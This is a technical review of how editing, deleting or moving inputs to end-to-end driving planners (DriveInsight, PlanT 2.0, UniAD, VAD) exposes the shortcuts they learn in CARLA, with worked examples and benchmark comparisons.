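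In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) hid the outermost 20% of bird's-eye-view cells on each side from their planner's attention, which reduced the grid from 100 × 100 to 100 × 60 cells. The driving score rose from 66.86 to 71.79 when they hid the cells only at test time, and to 72.40 when they also hid them during training, so about 89% of the gain came without retraining. The planner can't attend to the hidden cells, so they need no replacement values.

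In this experiment, deletion improved the driving. Holtz and colleagues suspect that their planner had memorised landmarks in distant parts of the grid and was acting on them. The planner attended strongly to distant cells that were often hidden or irrelevant, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The average open-loop error was 1.45 m both with and without the test-time mask, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement.

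### What a zero means to DriveInsight

Li and colleagues randomly masked some inputs during training to discourage shortcuts, and turned masking off for testing. If masking meant setting an input to zero, the network had been trained on zeroed inputs, so its response to them is less likely to be a reaction to an off-distribution input. They don't report which inputs they masked, how often, or what value they used.

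The same training may also have made the planner less dependent on any one input. A network whose obstacle tokens are sometimes masked can lower its training loss by learning to find obstacles in the BEV grid as well. Some of the small changes in the table could result from DriveInsight's training, and a planner trained without masking might show larger ones.

Even when zero is a familiar input value, it can have an ordinary meaning. A current speed of zero describes a stationary vehicle, and a target point of (0, 0) puts the destination at the ego vehicle's position. If the network processes these values as real inputs, zeroing the target point gives it a false destination instead of removing the information. That could explain why the score falls so far even though the route is still available.

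The choice of filler can matter for BEV features too. Song and Hwang (2026), in *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, trained a small network to predict from BEV features whether obstacles lie along a candidate path, and altered its input without retraining it. Its cross-entropy error for obstacles was 0.337 with the correct input. The error rose by 0.015 when they set the surrounding features to zero, by 0.020 when they used features from another scene, and by 0.033 when they shuffled the positions of the cells. This network isn't a planner, but the same grid appeared more than twice as important under shuffling as under zeros.

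### Edits that the paper describes only in words

Li and colleagues also changed inputs to other plausible values and watched the vehicle. They give no counts or distances for these edits.

- **Traffic light colour.** When they changed a green light to red in the token, the vehicle slowed down and braked before the stop line.
- **Current speed.** With the speed fixed at 0 m/s, the planner put its waypoints close together and the vehicle crept forward, as if setting off. With the speed fixed at 10 m/s, the waypoints were further apart and the vehicle accelerated, though it still avoided obstacles.
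- **Map.** Random noise and random masking caused no significant increase in the vehicle leaving the road or getting stuck.
- **BEV features.** With random parts of the grid masked at test time, the vehicle was more likely to hit obstacles, run red lights, enter the wrong lane, leave the road or get stuck.
- **Route and target point.** Changing only one of them hardly affected where the vehicle went. Changing both let them steer it, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

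The light edit is better evidence than the traffic-light row of the table, because a red light is an ordinary input and braking is the right response to it. The speed edits show that the planner partly continues at whatever speed it is given. Gerstenecker and colleagues left speed out of PlanT 2.0 because of this shortcut. The speed edits may also explain the current-speed row. If zeroing the speed is the same edit as fixing it at 0 m/s, the vehicle would creep and complete less of its route, which is consistent with the fall in route completion from 99.26% to 93.36%.

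The navigation edits are hard to reconcile with the table. When only the route or only the target point was correct, the vehicle still went roughly where it should, so either input alone seems to be enough. Yet zeroing either one ruined the driving. Perhaps zeros disrupt the network in a way that a plausible wrong route doesn't, or perhaps the edits covered a few easy moments while the table covers whole drives. Without numbers for the edits, we can't tell which explanation is right.

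### When the plan has two sources for the same obstacle

The first section described two cars side by side, either of which is enough reason to stop. In DriveInsight, the same problem can arise with a single vehicle, because the planner can get information about that vehicle from either the grid or the token.

Here is an invented example. A van blocks the lane. Let g be 1 if the BEV grid contains the van and 0 if someone has blanked it there, and let t be 1 or 0 in the same way for the van's token. One planner adds up the evidence as

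E = 0.8g + 0.7t

and stops if E is at least 0.5. Its plan then ends after 9 m. Otherwise it continues at 8 m/s for three seconds and covers 24 m. Another planner takes no notice of the token and uses E = 0.8g with the same threshold.

| Deleted | Planner that uses grid and token | Planner that uses only the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E = 1.5, stops after 9 m | E = 0.8, stops after 9 m |
| Token | E = 0.8, stops after 9 m | E = 0.8, stops after 9 m |
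| Van in the grid | E = 0.7, stops after 9 m | E = 0, drives 24 m |
| Both | E = 0, drives 24 m | E = 0, drives 24 m |

For the planner that uses both the token and the bird's-eye-view features, deleting either one alone doesn't change the plan, but deleting both makes it 15 m longer. Deleting only the token changes neither planner's plan, so we can't tell from a null result which planner we have. We also can't conclude that the planner ignores the van, because both planners stop for it.

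Neuroscientists have met the same problem in mice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on brain activity that precedes a planned movement. The activity soon recovered when the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to respond.

DriveInsight is probably somewhere between the two invented planners. Masking parts of the grid led to more collisions even though the planner still had the obstacle tokens, so the tokens at best partly make up for the missing grid features. The masks also removed the road, so some of the collisions may have come from poor steering. The planner doesn't seem to ignore the tokens, though. Li and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how much the waypoints would move after a tiny change in an input,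 and found that the plan was more sensitive to the obstacle tokens when an obstacle was ahead.

This is compatible with the null result in the table. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas deletion is a large change, and evidence from the grid can compensate for the deleted information. The driving score is also coarse. It stays the same if the plan shifts by half a metre but the vehicle still finishes the route without hitting anything. Li and colleagues don't report the plan change r_i, which would have shown such a shift.

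Zeroing the BEV features and the obstacle tokens together would help show whether the planner uses the tokens as a backup. The driving score was 51.66 with only the BEV features zeroed. With both zeroed, it should fall further if the tokens are a backup and stay about the same if the planner ignores them. The paper reports no such test. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on the 32 routes would take 1,440 drives of 70 m, which is easily feasible in a simulator.

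Inputs can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when the planner needs both. Zeroing the traffic-light token led to many infractions, and masking parts of the BEV grid made the vehicle more likely to run red lights even though the token was intact. The planner may need the token for the colour and the grid for the position of the stop line. In that case, deleting either one does the full damage, and deleting both adds little. So we can't read the losses in the table as shares of the planner's performance. The four largest add up to 226.5 points, from a baseline of 95.30.

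### Blanking the cells under one vehicle

Zeroing the whole grid removes the road along with the traffic, and random masks cover cells regardless of what they contain. A researcher would have to edit only one van's cells to find out whether a planner uses that van's BEV features.

The edit itself is simple. Song and Hwang use a suitable formula for a different purpose, which is to hide the cells along candidate paths while they pretrain a BEV encoder:

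F_mask = (1 − M) ⊙ F + M ⊙ m

Here F is the grid of features, M is 1 in the cells to replace and 0 elsewhere, m is the filler vector, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. To blank out a single van, M would be 1 in the cells under the van's box.

The grid for the smaller version of VAD has 100 × 100 cells and covers 30 m across the road and 60 m along it, so each cell measures 0.3 by 0.6 m. Covering the van from the first section, which is 5.5 m long and 2 m wide, takes at least 10 × 7 = 70 cells, or 0.7% of the grid. Adding a margin of one cell on every side raises this to 108 cells and probably includes some of the kerb.

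A simulator also provides a better replacement for the van's features than zeros. One could run the perception stages on the same moment with and without the van, then replace the van's cells in the first grid with the corresponding cells from the second. The planner would then receive features of empty road, which also occur in its training data. Blanking an equally large patch of empty road elsewhere would show how much the plan changes simply because the grid was altered.

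Even then, some of the van would probably remain. Song and Hwang point out that masking removes the features in the selected cells but not information that the network encoded before the masking. DriveInsight's design offers several ways for this information to spread:

- **Uncertain depth.** The van's rear is 6.25 m ahead. If the network gives a pixel on the rear door a 20% chance of being a metre closer, a fifth of that pixel's features land on the road between the ego vehicle and the van, outside the van's box.
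- **Convolutions.** A convolution over 3 × 3 cells carries information one cell further in every direction, so five of them in a row can carry it five cells.
- **Averages over the whole grid.** DriveInsight uses squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each feature over the grid and use the result to rescale that feature everywhere. The van can therefore have a slight effect on every cell.
- **Stored frames.** If a researcher blanks the van in the current grid before the planner merges it with its memory, the earlier grids put the van back. Blanking it after the merge works for the current plan, but the van returns in the next one if the memory contains the unedited grid.

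The memory makes deletion especially difficult because DriveInsight stores grids that it has already merged with earlier ones, so a trace of the van can remain after the frame in which the sensors saw it. A clean deletion would have to cover every stored frame and, for a moving vehicle, track its position from frame to frame. In DriveInsight, the researcher would also have to delete the van's obstacle token. In UniAD and VAD, queries computed from the grid may still contain information about the van.

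Running the scene with and without the van would also show how much information about the van had leaked into cells outside its box. Suppose that copying the whole van-free grid, including the stored frames, makes the plan 15 m longer, but copying only the 70 cells in the box makes it 4 m longer. Then much of the information about the van that the planner uses lies outside the box. The effects of copying the cells inside and outside the box wouldn't simply add up to 15 m, because neighbouring cells can be redundant, as the grid and the token can.

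A short literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that deletes, swaps or inserts the BEV cells of a single object in a planner, though one may exist. Several come close. Holtz and colleagues hid regions at the edges of the grid, regardless of content. *BirdDreams* (2026) lets users add a vehicle to a drawn top view of a scene, but a model uses that drawing to generate video, and no planner features are edited. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes how to switch off a learned feature inside a driving model, but the change applies to every scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) also changes learned features, in a planner with one camera and no BEV grid. It edits individual objects only in the camera image.

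Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do remove single objects, but from the input to PlanT 2.0, where this is much easier. Each vehicle has its own token and the top-down map shows only the road layout, so deleting a vehicle's token removes it from the input.

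## PlanT 2.0: moving, adding and removing objects

In November 2025, Gerstenecker and colleagues at the University of Tübingen published PlanT 2.0 and examined how its plans changed when they edited its input. They moved a construction site, deleted traffic cones, turned the ego vehicle on the spot and changed the speed limit. Several of the resulting plans would have caused a crash, although the planner had some of the best benchmark scores in CARLA.

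### What changed from PlanT

PlanT received vehicles and a route, whereas PlanT 2.0 receives six classes of object, each with its own learned linear map. PlanT 2.0 represents a red light or stop sign as a box across the road where the ego vehicle has to stop, and the box appears only while the light or sign applies to that vehicle. Deleting a token can therefore remove a red light, which was impossible in PlanT.

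PlanT 2.0's input includes static objects only if they belong to a construction site, because Gerstenecker and colleagues considered these the only static obstacles that matter in CARLA. Every static-object token in training therefore represented an object at a construction site.

Three more tokens describe the road. One encodes 20 route points a metre apart, and another gives the speed limit as one of four learned vectors. ResNet-18, a standard image network, produces the third from a top-down image of the surrounding 64 × 64 m, which shows the road surface and its solid and broken lane markings at half a metre per pixel. PlanT 2.0 receives objects up to 100 m ahead and 50 m behind, compared with 30 m for PlanT.

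PlanT 2.0 outputs eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, which set the speed, and 20 path points, a metre apart, which set the steering. The controller calculates the target speed from the gap between the third and fourth waypoints, so a gap of 2.5 m means 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Because the path is separate from the speed, a researcher can measure a swerve after an intervention even if the speed also changes.

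### Its standing on the benchmarks

PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 recorded moments of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the true state of the simulator. The table compares the two.

| Benchmark | Routes | Measure | PlanT 2.0 | PDM-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36, about 1.5 km each | Driving score | 74.7 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive | 220, about 150 m each | Driving score | 92.4 | 97.02 |
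| CARLA validation routes | 20, averaging 12.4 km | Normalised driving score | 28.6 | 61.55 |

The validation routes include the harder scenarios that CARLA introduced with its second leaderboard, which Longest6 v2 lacks. On these routes, PlanT 2.0 covered 90.6% of the distance and PDM-Lite covered 92.35%, so the large gap between their scores comes mostly from infractions. TransFuser++ (TF++), a planner that uses a camera and lidar, scored 4.94 on the same routes.

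The score of 28.6 is probably slightly inflated. Gerstenecker and colleagues tried nine combinations of output format and decoder on these routes and kept the best. Their training data also included the town where the routes lie, and a version trained without that town scored 13.4. Still, 92.4 was the best Bench2Drive score for a learned planner in their comparison. A month later, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.2 for TFv6, a successor to TF++ that uses camera, lidar and radar.

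### The construction site

In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a large warning sign stands in the ego vehicle's lane with traffic cones behind it, and the vehicle has to go around them. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited this scene in three ways.

First, the researchers moved the whole site to the opposite lane. This freed the ego vehicle's lane, so a sound planner would have driven straight on, but PlanT 2.0 still planned the same kind of detour. It also changed its path when they moved the site to the right, beside the road. Then they put the site back and deleted only the cones. The sign still blocked the lane, so the detour was still necessary, but PlanT 2.0 planned to drive straight ahead.

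The planner's input contained enough information to tell whether the site blocked its route. On a straight road, moving the site across by one lane shifts every box in it sideways by roughly 3.5 m, and the route token shows where the ego vehicle is supposed to go. But in training, the right response to roadworks was a detour, so the planner could do well by treating cones as a signal to change lanes. Leaving out all other static objects may have made this shortcut easier to learn, because the training data then contained no static object the planner could safely ignore.

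A separate comparison suggests that CARLA rarely requires a planner to work out which lane an obstacle is in. PlanT 2.0 scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive when trained without the road image and 92.4 when trained with it, a difference well within the spread between training runs.

The researchers chose these three edits to one kind of scene because the edits exposed a fault, and the results are pictures of single plans. The same team later repeated the test with the planner driving. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios lack. They ran every planner with three random seeds and combined its driving score and success rate, the share of routes completed without a fault, into a harmonic mean, which is zero if either number is zero.

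With the cones removed and the sign left in place, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, so it failed every run. With a construction site to the right of the road, it made a full evasive manoeuvre. So the results from single plans were not chance results. But the benchmark has about six pairs for each of its 17 kinds of scenario, and the missing cones are only one variant of one kind, so the fall to zero may come from very few locations.

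PlanT 2.0 gets true object positions from the simulator, so changing the scene introduces no detection errors. Changing the scene initially amounts to the same intervention as changing the tokens, and Fail2Drive then simulates the consequences.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested adding objects. When they put a single mailbox on the centre line, where the ego vehicle could pass it without leaving its lane, PlanT 2.0 swerved widely. They attribute this to the mailbox standing where a cone would stand at a construction site. The mailbox's token also represents it only as a small stationary box, so the planner has little besides size and position to distinguish it from a cone. In the scenarios where the planner should ignore the new object, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 13.7%, the largest drop among the seven learned planners tested.

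### Moving compared with deleting

Deleting an object shows whether the plan depends on it, but not which of the object's properties matter. For example, one hypothetical planner changes lanes if a static object overlaps its route, while another does so if there are cones anywhere ahead.

| Edit | Planner that checks its route | Planner that looks for cones |
|---|---|---|
| None: sign and cones in the ego lane | Detour | Detour |
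| Whole site deleted | Straight on | Straight on |
| Whole site moved to the opposite lane | Straight on | Detour |
| Cones deleted, sign left in the ego lane | Detour | Straight on |

Deleting the whole site changes both plans in the same way. If the detour shifts ten of the 20 path points sideways by 3.5 m, each plan changes by 3.5 × √10, or about 11 m. Moving the site distinguishes the planners, because the same objects are still present and only their geometry changes. The first planner's plan changes by about 11 m, while the second's stays the same.

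In this case, the small plan change indicates a fault. Ranking objects by plan change, as in the earlier sections, would not reveal it. To interpret the effect of moving an object, a researcher has to know what the right plan would be after the move.

The last row of the table shows that a deletion can also distinguish the planners, provided it leaves the reason for the detour in place. In both of the last two rows, PlanT 2.0 behaves like the planner that looks for cones.

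Moving an object also has the advantage of needing no filler, since the number of tokens stays the same and each contains a plausible box. But it can't fully replace deletion. If the plan doesn't change when an object is moved, the planner may be responding only to the object's presence, or it may not be using the object at all. For PlanT 2.0, the missing cones rule out the second possibility.

Moving an object in small steps can also show where the behaviour changes. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) did this in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, in closed loop, with three separately trained checkpoints of PlanT 2.0. They parked a car on each side of the road and narrowed the gap between the cars in twelve steps, from 3.64 m to zero. The ego vehicle is 1.84 m wide, but they count any gap below 2.30 m as blocked, which allows for mirrors and some clearance. They ran each width with three traffic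 seeds.

A sound planner would stop at the four widths where the way was blocked. One PlanT 2.0 checkpoint stopped in 3 of its 12 runs at these widths, and the other two never stopped. TF++ stopped in all 12. In another test, the vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic, and none of the PlanT 2.0 checkpoints waited when the gaps were too short. PDM-Lite waited in 13 of 29 such runs.

The width below which a gap counts as "blocked" is a convention, and the first checkpoint got through the blocked 2.07 m gap three times without touching either car. But the result doesn't depend on that width, since the other blocked gaps include a completely closed one. The differences between checkpoints also matter for the original edits, because Gerstenecker and colleagues trained three versions of PlanT 2.0 but don't report whether the plans in their pictures look the same in all three.

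### Moving the ego vehicle

In three other edits, the researchers left the traffic alone and moved the ego vehicle.

Gerstenecker and colleagues first placed the car closer and closer to a construction site. At a moderate distance, PlanT 2.0 planned a correct path around the obstacle. From the two nearer positions, it kept roughly the same gradual lane change, and its path ran into the obstacle. A sound planner would have turned more sharply, or stopped if there were no room. The researchers found that PDM-Lite's lane changes in the training data hardly vary, and PlanT 2.0 seems to have memorised that one curve.

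Then they rotated the ego vehicle while it stood behind an obstacle with cars approaching in the other lane. The correct response is to wait, whichever way the vehicle points. In all four scenes they tested, PlanT 2.0 planned to wait at small angles, but at about 10 to 15 degrees its predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed. They attribute this to PDM-Lite pulling out only when the road is clear. Because the road was always clear when PDM-Lite's vehicle was at an angle, the planner can use its own heading instead of checking for traffic.

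The explanation is plausible, but the edit changes a lot at once. PlanT 2.0 receives positions relative to the ego vehicle, so rotating the vehicle by 15 degrees rotates everything else the other way. A car 40 m ahead moves about 10 m to the side in the planner's coordinates. The planner may go because it associates its own angle with a clear road, or because it locates the oncoming car incorrectly. If the researchers applied the range limit again after the rotation, a car 80 m ahead would drop out of the input at 30 degrees but not at 15.

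Deleting the oncoming cars at each angle would test whether the jump occurs because the planner stops using them. If deletion changes the plan at 0 degrees but not at 15, the planner has stopped using those cars. If it still changes the plan at 15 degrees, the planner is still using them and the jump needs another explanation. The test would take a few milliseconds per scene, but the PlanT 2.0 paper doesn't report it.

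The third edit uses a scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. It shifts the ego vehicle towards the parked car at one moment before that car has moved. As the distance shrank to 6 m, the predicted speed fell, as if the planner expected the car to pull out. Below 6 m, the planner predicted 36 km/h, which would lead to a collision once the car moved.

It isn't obvious what a sound planner should do in this scene. The token shows a stationary car at the kerb, and a driver who stopped for every such car would never get down the street. PlanT 2.0 slows down because the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario and so reveals what will happen next. Gerstenecker and colleagues call the slowing "expected behaviour", but it is already a response to CARLA's script. The planner is clearly wrong to predict at 7 m that the car will pull out and then drop that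 prediction at 5 m, since nothing about the car has changed.

The plans for the late cut-in are informative even if the scene lies outside the training data, because PlanT 2.0's own driving can produce it. CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to decide when to release the parked car, so if the planner brakes too early, the car stays put and the ego vehicle rolls up beside it. The paper reports that this led to collisions. The plans for the rotated vehicle may be less informative, because the paper doesn't report how often a vehicle in closed-loop driving ends up at 15 degrees with traffic still coming.

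### Raising the speed limit in front of a pedestrian

In the last edit, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed only the speed limit token, setting it to 50, 100 and 120 km/h in a scene where a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. The pedestrian was in the same place each time, so the planned stopping point should have stayed the same, but it moved closer to the pedestrian as the limit rose.

PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the ego vehicle's speed and apparently uses the speed limit to estimate it. In training, vehicles on 120 km/h roads were usually going fast, so the waypoints describe how a fast vehicle would brake. Suppose the plan brakes from 120 km/h at 8 m/s². Between the third and fourth waypoints, just under a second into the plan, the planned speed is still about 95 km/h. If the ego vehicle is doing 40 km/h, the controller will accelerate towards the pedestrian.

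This is the cleanest of the edits because each value is an ordinary input and everything else stays fixed. But it comes from one scene, and the example of the accelerating vehicle is calculated rather than observed. Gerstenecker and colleagues say only that acceleration could happen. The fault arose because they left out the vehicle's speed to avoid a different shortcut, and the planner learned to use a substitute for it.

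None of the edits has a noise threshold, but a jump from near standstill to 10 m/s is far above the threshold Lusvarghi and Gozalvez later set for PlanT 2.0's planned speed.

### Is the expert to blame?

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace most of these faults to the training data. CARLA has too few kinds of obstacle, they argue, and PDM-Lite drives in too uniform a way. They recommend more varied scenarios, more varied demonstrations and wider safety margins. (PDM-Lite passes obstacles so closely that PlanT 2.0, copying it with small errors, sometimes grazes them when it returns to its lane.)

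Testing this would have required changing the training data, retraining the planner and repeating the edits. The researchers did retrain it without one town, without the road image, with a shorter range and with other outputs. But none of these versions learned from a different expert or from more varied obstacles, and the researchers don't report repeating the edits on any of them.

The paper's own results show that data can't be the only factor in performance. With the same data and simple decoder, a planner that used waypoints for both steering and speed scored 8.1 on the validation routes, while one that used separate path points and waypoints scored 28.6.

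TF++ provides a better comparison because the dataset for PlanT 2.0 is a modified version of the one for TF++, yet the two planners learned different shortcuts. Fail2Drive found that TF++ depends on the warning sign. Removing the sign lowered its combined score from 33.15 to 0. PlanT 2.0 ignores the sign and depends on the cones. At the blocked gap between parked cars, TF++ stopped every time, while PlanT 2.0 rarely or never did. The recordings seem to allow several shortcuts, and the network and its inputs influence which one it learns.

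Nguyen and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They changed PDM-Lite so that it ignores road users its student's cameras can't see, brakes near visible hazards and leaves more room for oncoming cars at junctions. They then retrained TF++ on the new recordings, keeping the network and the amount of data the same. Its driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive.

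Changing the expert can improve the student considerably, at least on longer routes. With the same new data, changing how the network receives its navigation targets added another eight points on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues blame the model for the faults that this change addressed. They didn't move any construction sites or rotate the vehicle, so we don't know whether the new recordings would remove the shortcuts in PlanT 2.0. Part of their change to the expert wouldn't apply to PlanT 2.0 anyway, because it receives the true positions of vehicles that a camera couldn't see.

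Bulat and colleagues found one case where both expert and student fail. A vending machine stuck out about half a metre into the lane, leaving enough room to pass. PlanT 2.0 got past without contact in only 6 of 108 runs. The expert, a version of PDM-Lite extended for Fail2Drive, hit the machine in all 36 of its runs. This fits the diagnosis, since an expert can't demonstrate how to handle a situation it can't handle itself. But TF++ passed cleanly in 8 of 36 runs and mostly stopped in the others, so learning from PDM-Lite doesn't make a collision inevitable.

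### Do the findings apply to planners with cameras?

PlanT 2.0 reads object lists and doesn't have to detect anything, so its faults might be peculiar to planners of that kind. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most of the faults come from the dataset and the expert, which sensor-based planners in CARLA share, so the conclusions probably apply to those planners too. They add that some faults may be specific to CARLA's scenarios.

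The reply assumes that the diagnosis is correct, but they hadn't tested it. Fail2Drive gives more direct evidence. The table shows the combined scores on the standard and changed routes for the four planners that drove well on the standard routes.

| Planner | Input | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True objects | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
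| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |

All four planners do worse when familiar cues change, and all four mostly fail to avoid unfamiliar kinds of obstacles. PlanT 2.0's performance drops the most even though it receives the exact position of every object, so better detection alone wouldn't fix the problem. All four seem to rely on CARLA's recurring patterns.

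The specific shortcuts carry over less well between planners. PlanT 2.0 relies on the cones and TF++ on the sign, while SimLingo lost only about a quarter of its score on the altered construction sites. When an ordinary car rather than an emergency vehicle took the ego vehicle's right of way, collisions rose noticeably for PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo. For PlanT 2.0, this swap mainly changes the class in one token. Editing tokens in one planner is therefore a good way to find out what to test in another, but the other planner still has to be tested separately.

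### Attempts at repair

Two papers from August 2026 improve the results of sensor-based planners on the changed Fail2Drive routes. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) lets SimLingo drive CARLA's training routes and then trains it further using those drives. This could plausibly help with states that an expert never gets into, such as the late cut-in. The retrained planner did better than the original on the changed routes.

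*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) leaves the trained planner, TFv6, unchanged and adds a set of rules that can override it. The success rate on the changed routes rose by 10.6 points, a relative gain of 15%, but the driving score rose by only 0.6%. The driving score increases with distance covered, so a vehicle that correctly waits can score lower than one that keeps driving and crashes further along. The rules may prevent a collision, but they don't change what the planner relies on, so editing TFv6's input would presumably reveal the same dependence as before.

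Nobody appears to have retrained PlanT 2.0 on more varied construction sites and repeated the original edits. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Gerstenecker and colleagues have released the code, trained model and dataset, and training takes about six hours on two older graphics cards. One could add recordings with sites in the opposite lane and beside the road, train three versions with them and three with an equal amount of added ordinary driving, and then move the site in a few hundred scenes. If only the first three drive straight past it, the lack of variety in the data was at least part of the cause of the original model's behavior.

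## UniAD and VAD: where a token can be deleted and what remains of the object

PlanT 2.0 represents each object with a single token, so a researcher can delete an object with one edit. UniAD and VAD compute everything from camera images, and information about a parked van ends up in several places: the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, the van's own query, the queries of nearby road users, and a memory of earlier frames. Deleting it from one place may not change the plan if it remains in the others.

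Much later work builds on UniAD and VAD. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes UniAD as a turning point for the field and VAD as a further advance in the same direction. AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD, two recent attempts to remove shortcuts, are based on VAD.

### UniAD, from the cameras to the collision check

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material*, give the sizes of UniAD's parts. For each frame, the network goes through these steps:

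1. **Grid.** An encoder turns the camera images into 200 × 200 BEV cells, each 0.512 m across and holding 256 numbers. The parked van from the first section covers about 44 of the 40,000 cells. The encoder also uses features from earlier frames.
2. **Tracking.** Detection queries search the grid for new objects. Once a query has found one, UniAD carries it over to the next frame as a track query. One extra query represents the ego vehicle.
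3. **Mapping.** Another set of queries collects lanes, dividers and crossings from the grid.
4. **Motion forecasting.** Each agent gets six motion queries, one for each possible future. They attend to the other agents, to the map, and to the grid cells around the agent's predicted end point. The ego query goes through the same process.
5. **Occupancy.** UniAD predicts which cells each agent will occupy now and over the next two seconds. It combines the grid with a feature vector for each agent, made from the agent's track query, position and motion queries.
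6. **Planning.** The planner merges the ego query from tracking, the ego query from motion forecasting and a command (left, right or forward). The merged query attends to the whole grid and yields six waypoints over three seconds.
7. **Collision check.** An optimiser moves the waypoints away from cells that UniAD expects to be occupied. This step runs only at test time.

The van's track query seems the natural token to delete, because the number of tracked agents differs from scene to scene and a researcher can drop the query without replacing it. If the researcher removes it before motion forecasting, the other agents' forecasts can no longer use it, and the occupancy step has no agent to assign the van's cells to. Zeroing the query would work less well, because UniAD supplies each agent's position separately and the van's position would remain.

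Even after a clean deletion, the grid still contains information about the van, and the planner attends to all the cells in step 6, including the 44 under the van. The ego query may also contain information about the van, because it passes through tracking with the object queries, and queries in this kind of network normally exchange information. The planner receives that early version of the ego query directly, so deleting the van's query after tracking doesn't remove any information about the van already in the ego query.

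The deletion also lasts only one frame, because the van is still visible in the next frame and a detection query can detect it again as a new object. If the van's cells are blanked but its track query is left in place, the query persists after the edit, because UniAD removes a track query only after its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, or about four frames at the dataset's rate of two per second.

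This planner probably relies heavily on the grid. Hu and colleagues report a tracking recall of 0.467 on the nuScenes validation set, so the tracker missed more than half of the labelled objects. UniAD must therefore often plan around vehicles that are in the grid but have no query. If the tracker also missed many objects during training, that would have encouraged the planner to use the grid directly.

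A van without a track query is an in-distribution input for the planner, which helps deletion tests. But a small change in the plan after deletion may only mean that the grid gives the planner enough information without the query.

Hu and colleagues show a case where object tokens are missing because of tracking errors rather than deliberate deletion. A fast vehicle is approaching a junction where a stationary car is waiting. The tracker misses the fast vehicle in the first of two frames and the stationary car in both, but the planner's attention to the grid is strong at both vehicles' positions. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It shows that the grid still marks the vehicles, but testing whether the waypoints depend on those marks would require an edit, such as blanking the cells under the stationary car.

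### A swerve that the network didn't plan

The collision check can change the plan even when the learned planner has ignored the van. Let τ̂ be the learned waypoints and τ the adjusted ones. The optimiser looks for the τ with the lowest cost:

cost(τ) = λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs Σ_t Σ_c (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−‖τ_t − c‖² / (2σ²))

The first term keeps the waypoints near the learned ones. The second adds a penalty for every cell c that UniAD predicts will be occupied at time t and that lies within a distance of 5 of the waypoint. Hu and colleagues set σ to 1, λ_coord to 1 and λ_obs to 5.

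If the distances are in metres, the penalty from one cell falls to 55% of its maximum at 1.1 m and to about 1% at 3 m. In the first section's example, the near side of the van is 1.1 m from the middle of the ego vehicle's straight path. The optimiser would therefore push the waypoints left, away from the van, even if the network had planned to drive straight. A researcher who deletes the van's track query and compares only the final plans could see the swerve disappear and mistakenly conclude that the learned planner had been avoiding the van. Researchers can easily rule out this error by recording the waypoints before and after the collision check.

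The optimiser also allows the most precise intervention in UniAD. The learned waypoints are already fixed when it runs, so if a researcher erases the van from the occupancy map at that point, any change in the plan must come from the collision check. This tests a hand-written formula, not what the network has learned.

Hu and colleagues compared UniAD's performance with and without the whole optimisation step. The collision rate at three seconds was 1.05% with the step and 1.39% without it. The step also increased the average distance from the human driver's position after one second from 0.44 to 0.54 m. The optimiser isn't used in training, so this comparison needs only one trained network, unlike most of the comparisons in the UniAD paper.

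### VAD's shorter route to the plan

VAD also starts with a BEV grid, from which its 300 agent queries and 100 map elements draw their information. The agent queries then attend to one another and to the map, so a cyclist's forecast can account for a van in her way. Next, a learned ego query attends to the agent queries and then to the map queries. A small network turns the result into waypoints, using the driving command and, in some versions, the ego vehicle's speed and other motion data.

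VAD's ego query does not attend to the grid, and VAD does not check the finished plan for collisions. Jiang and colleagues use rules about collisions, road edges and lane direction only as extra penalties during training. Deleting the van's predicted path at test time would therefore not change the plan. Deleting the van's agent query should affect the plan more than it would in UniAD, because VAD's planner can't get the missing information from the grid.

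Some of the van can still get through:

- **Other agents.** The queries of nearby road users may contain information about the van from their earlier exchange.
- **The map.** Map queries come from the same grid. If the van hides part of the kerb, or the network treats the van's side as the edge of the free road, the map queries can reflect that.
- **Duplicates.** VAD has many more agent queries than most scenes have agents. Several may have picked up the van with low confidence, and deleting only the most confident one leaves the others.

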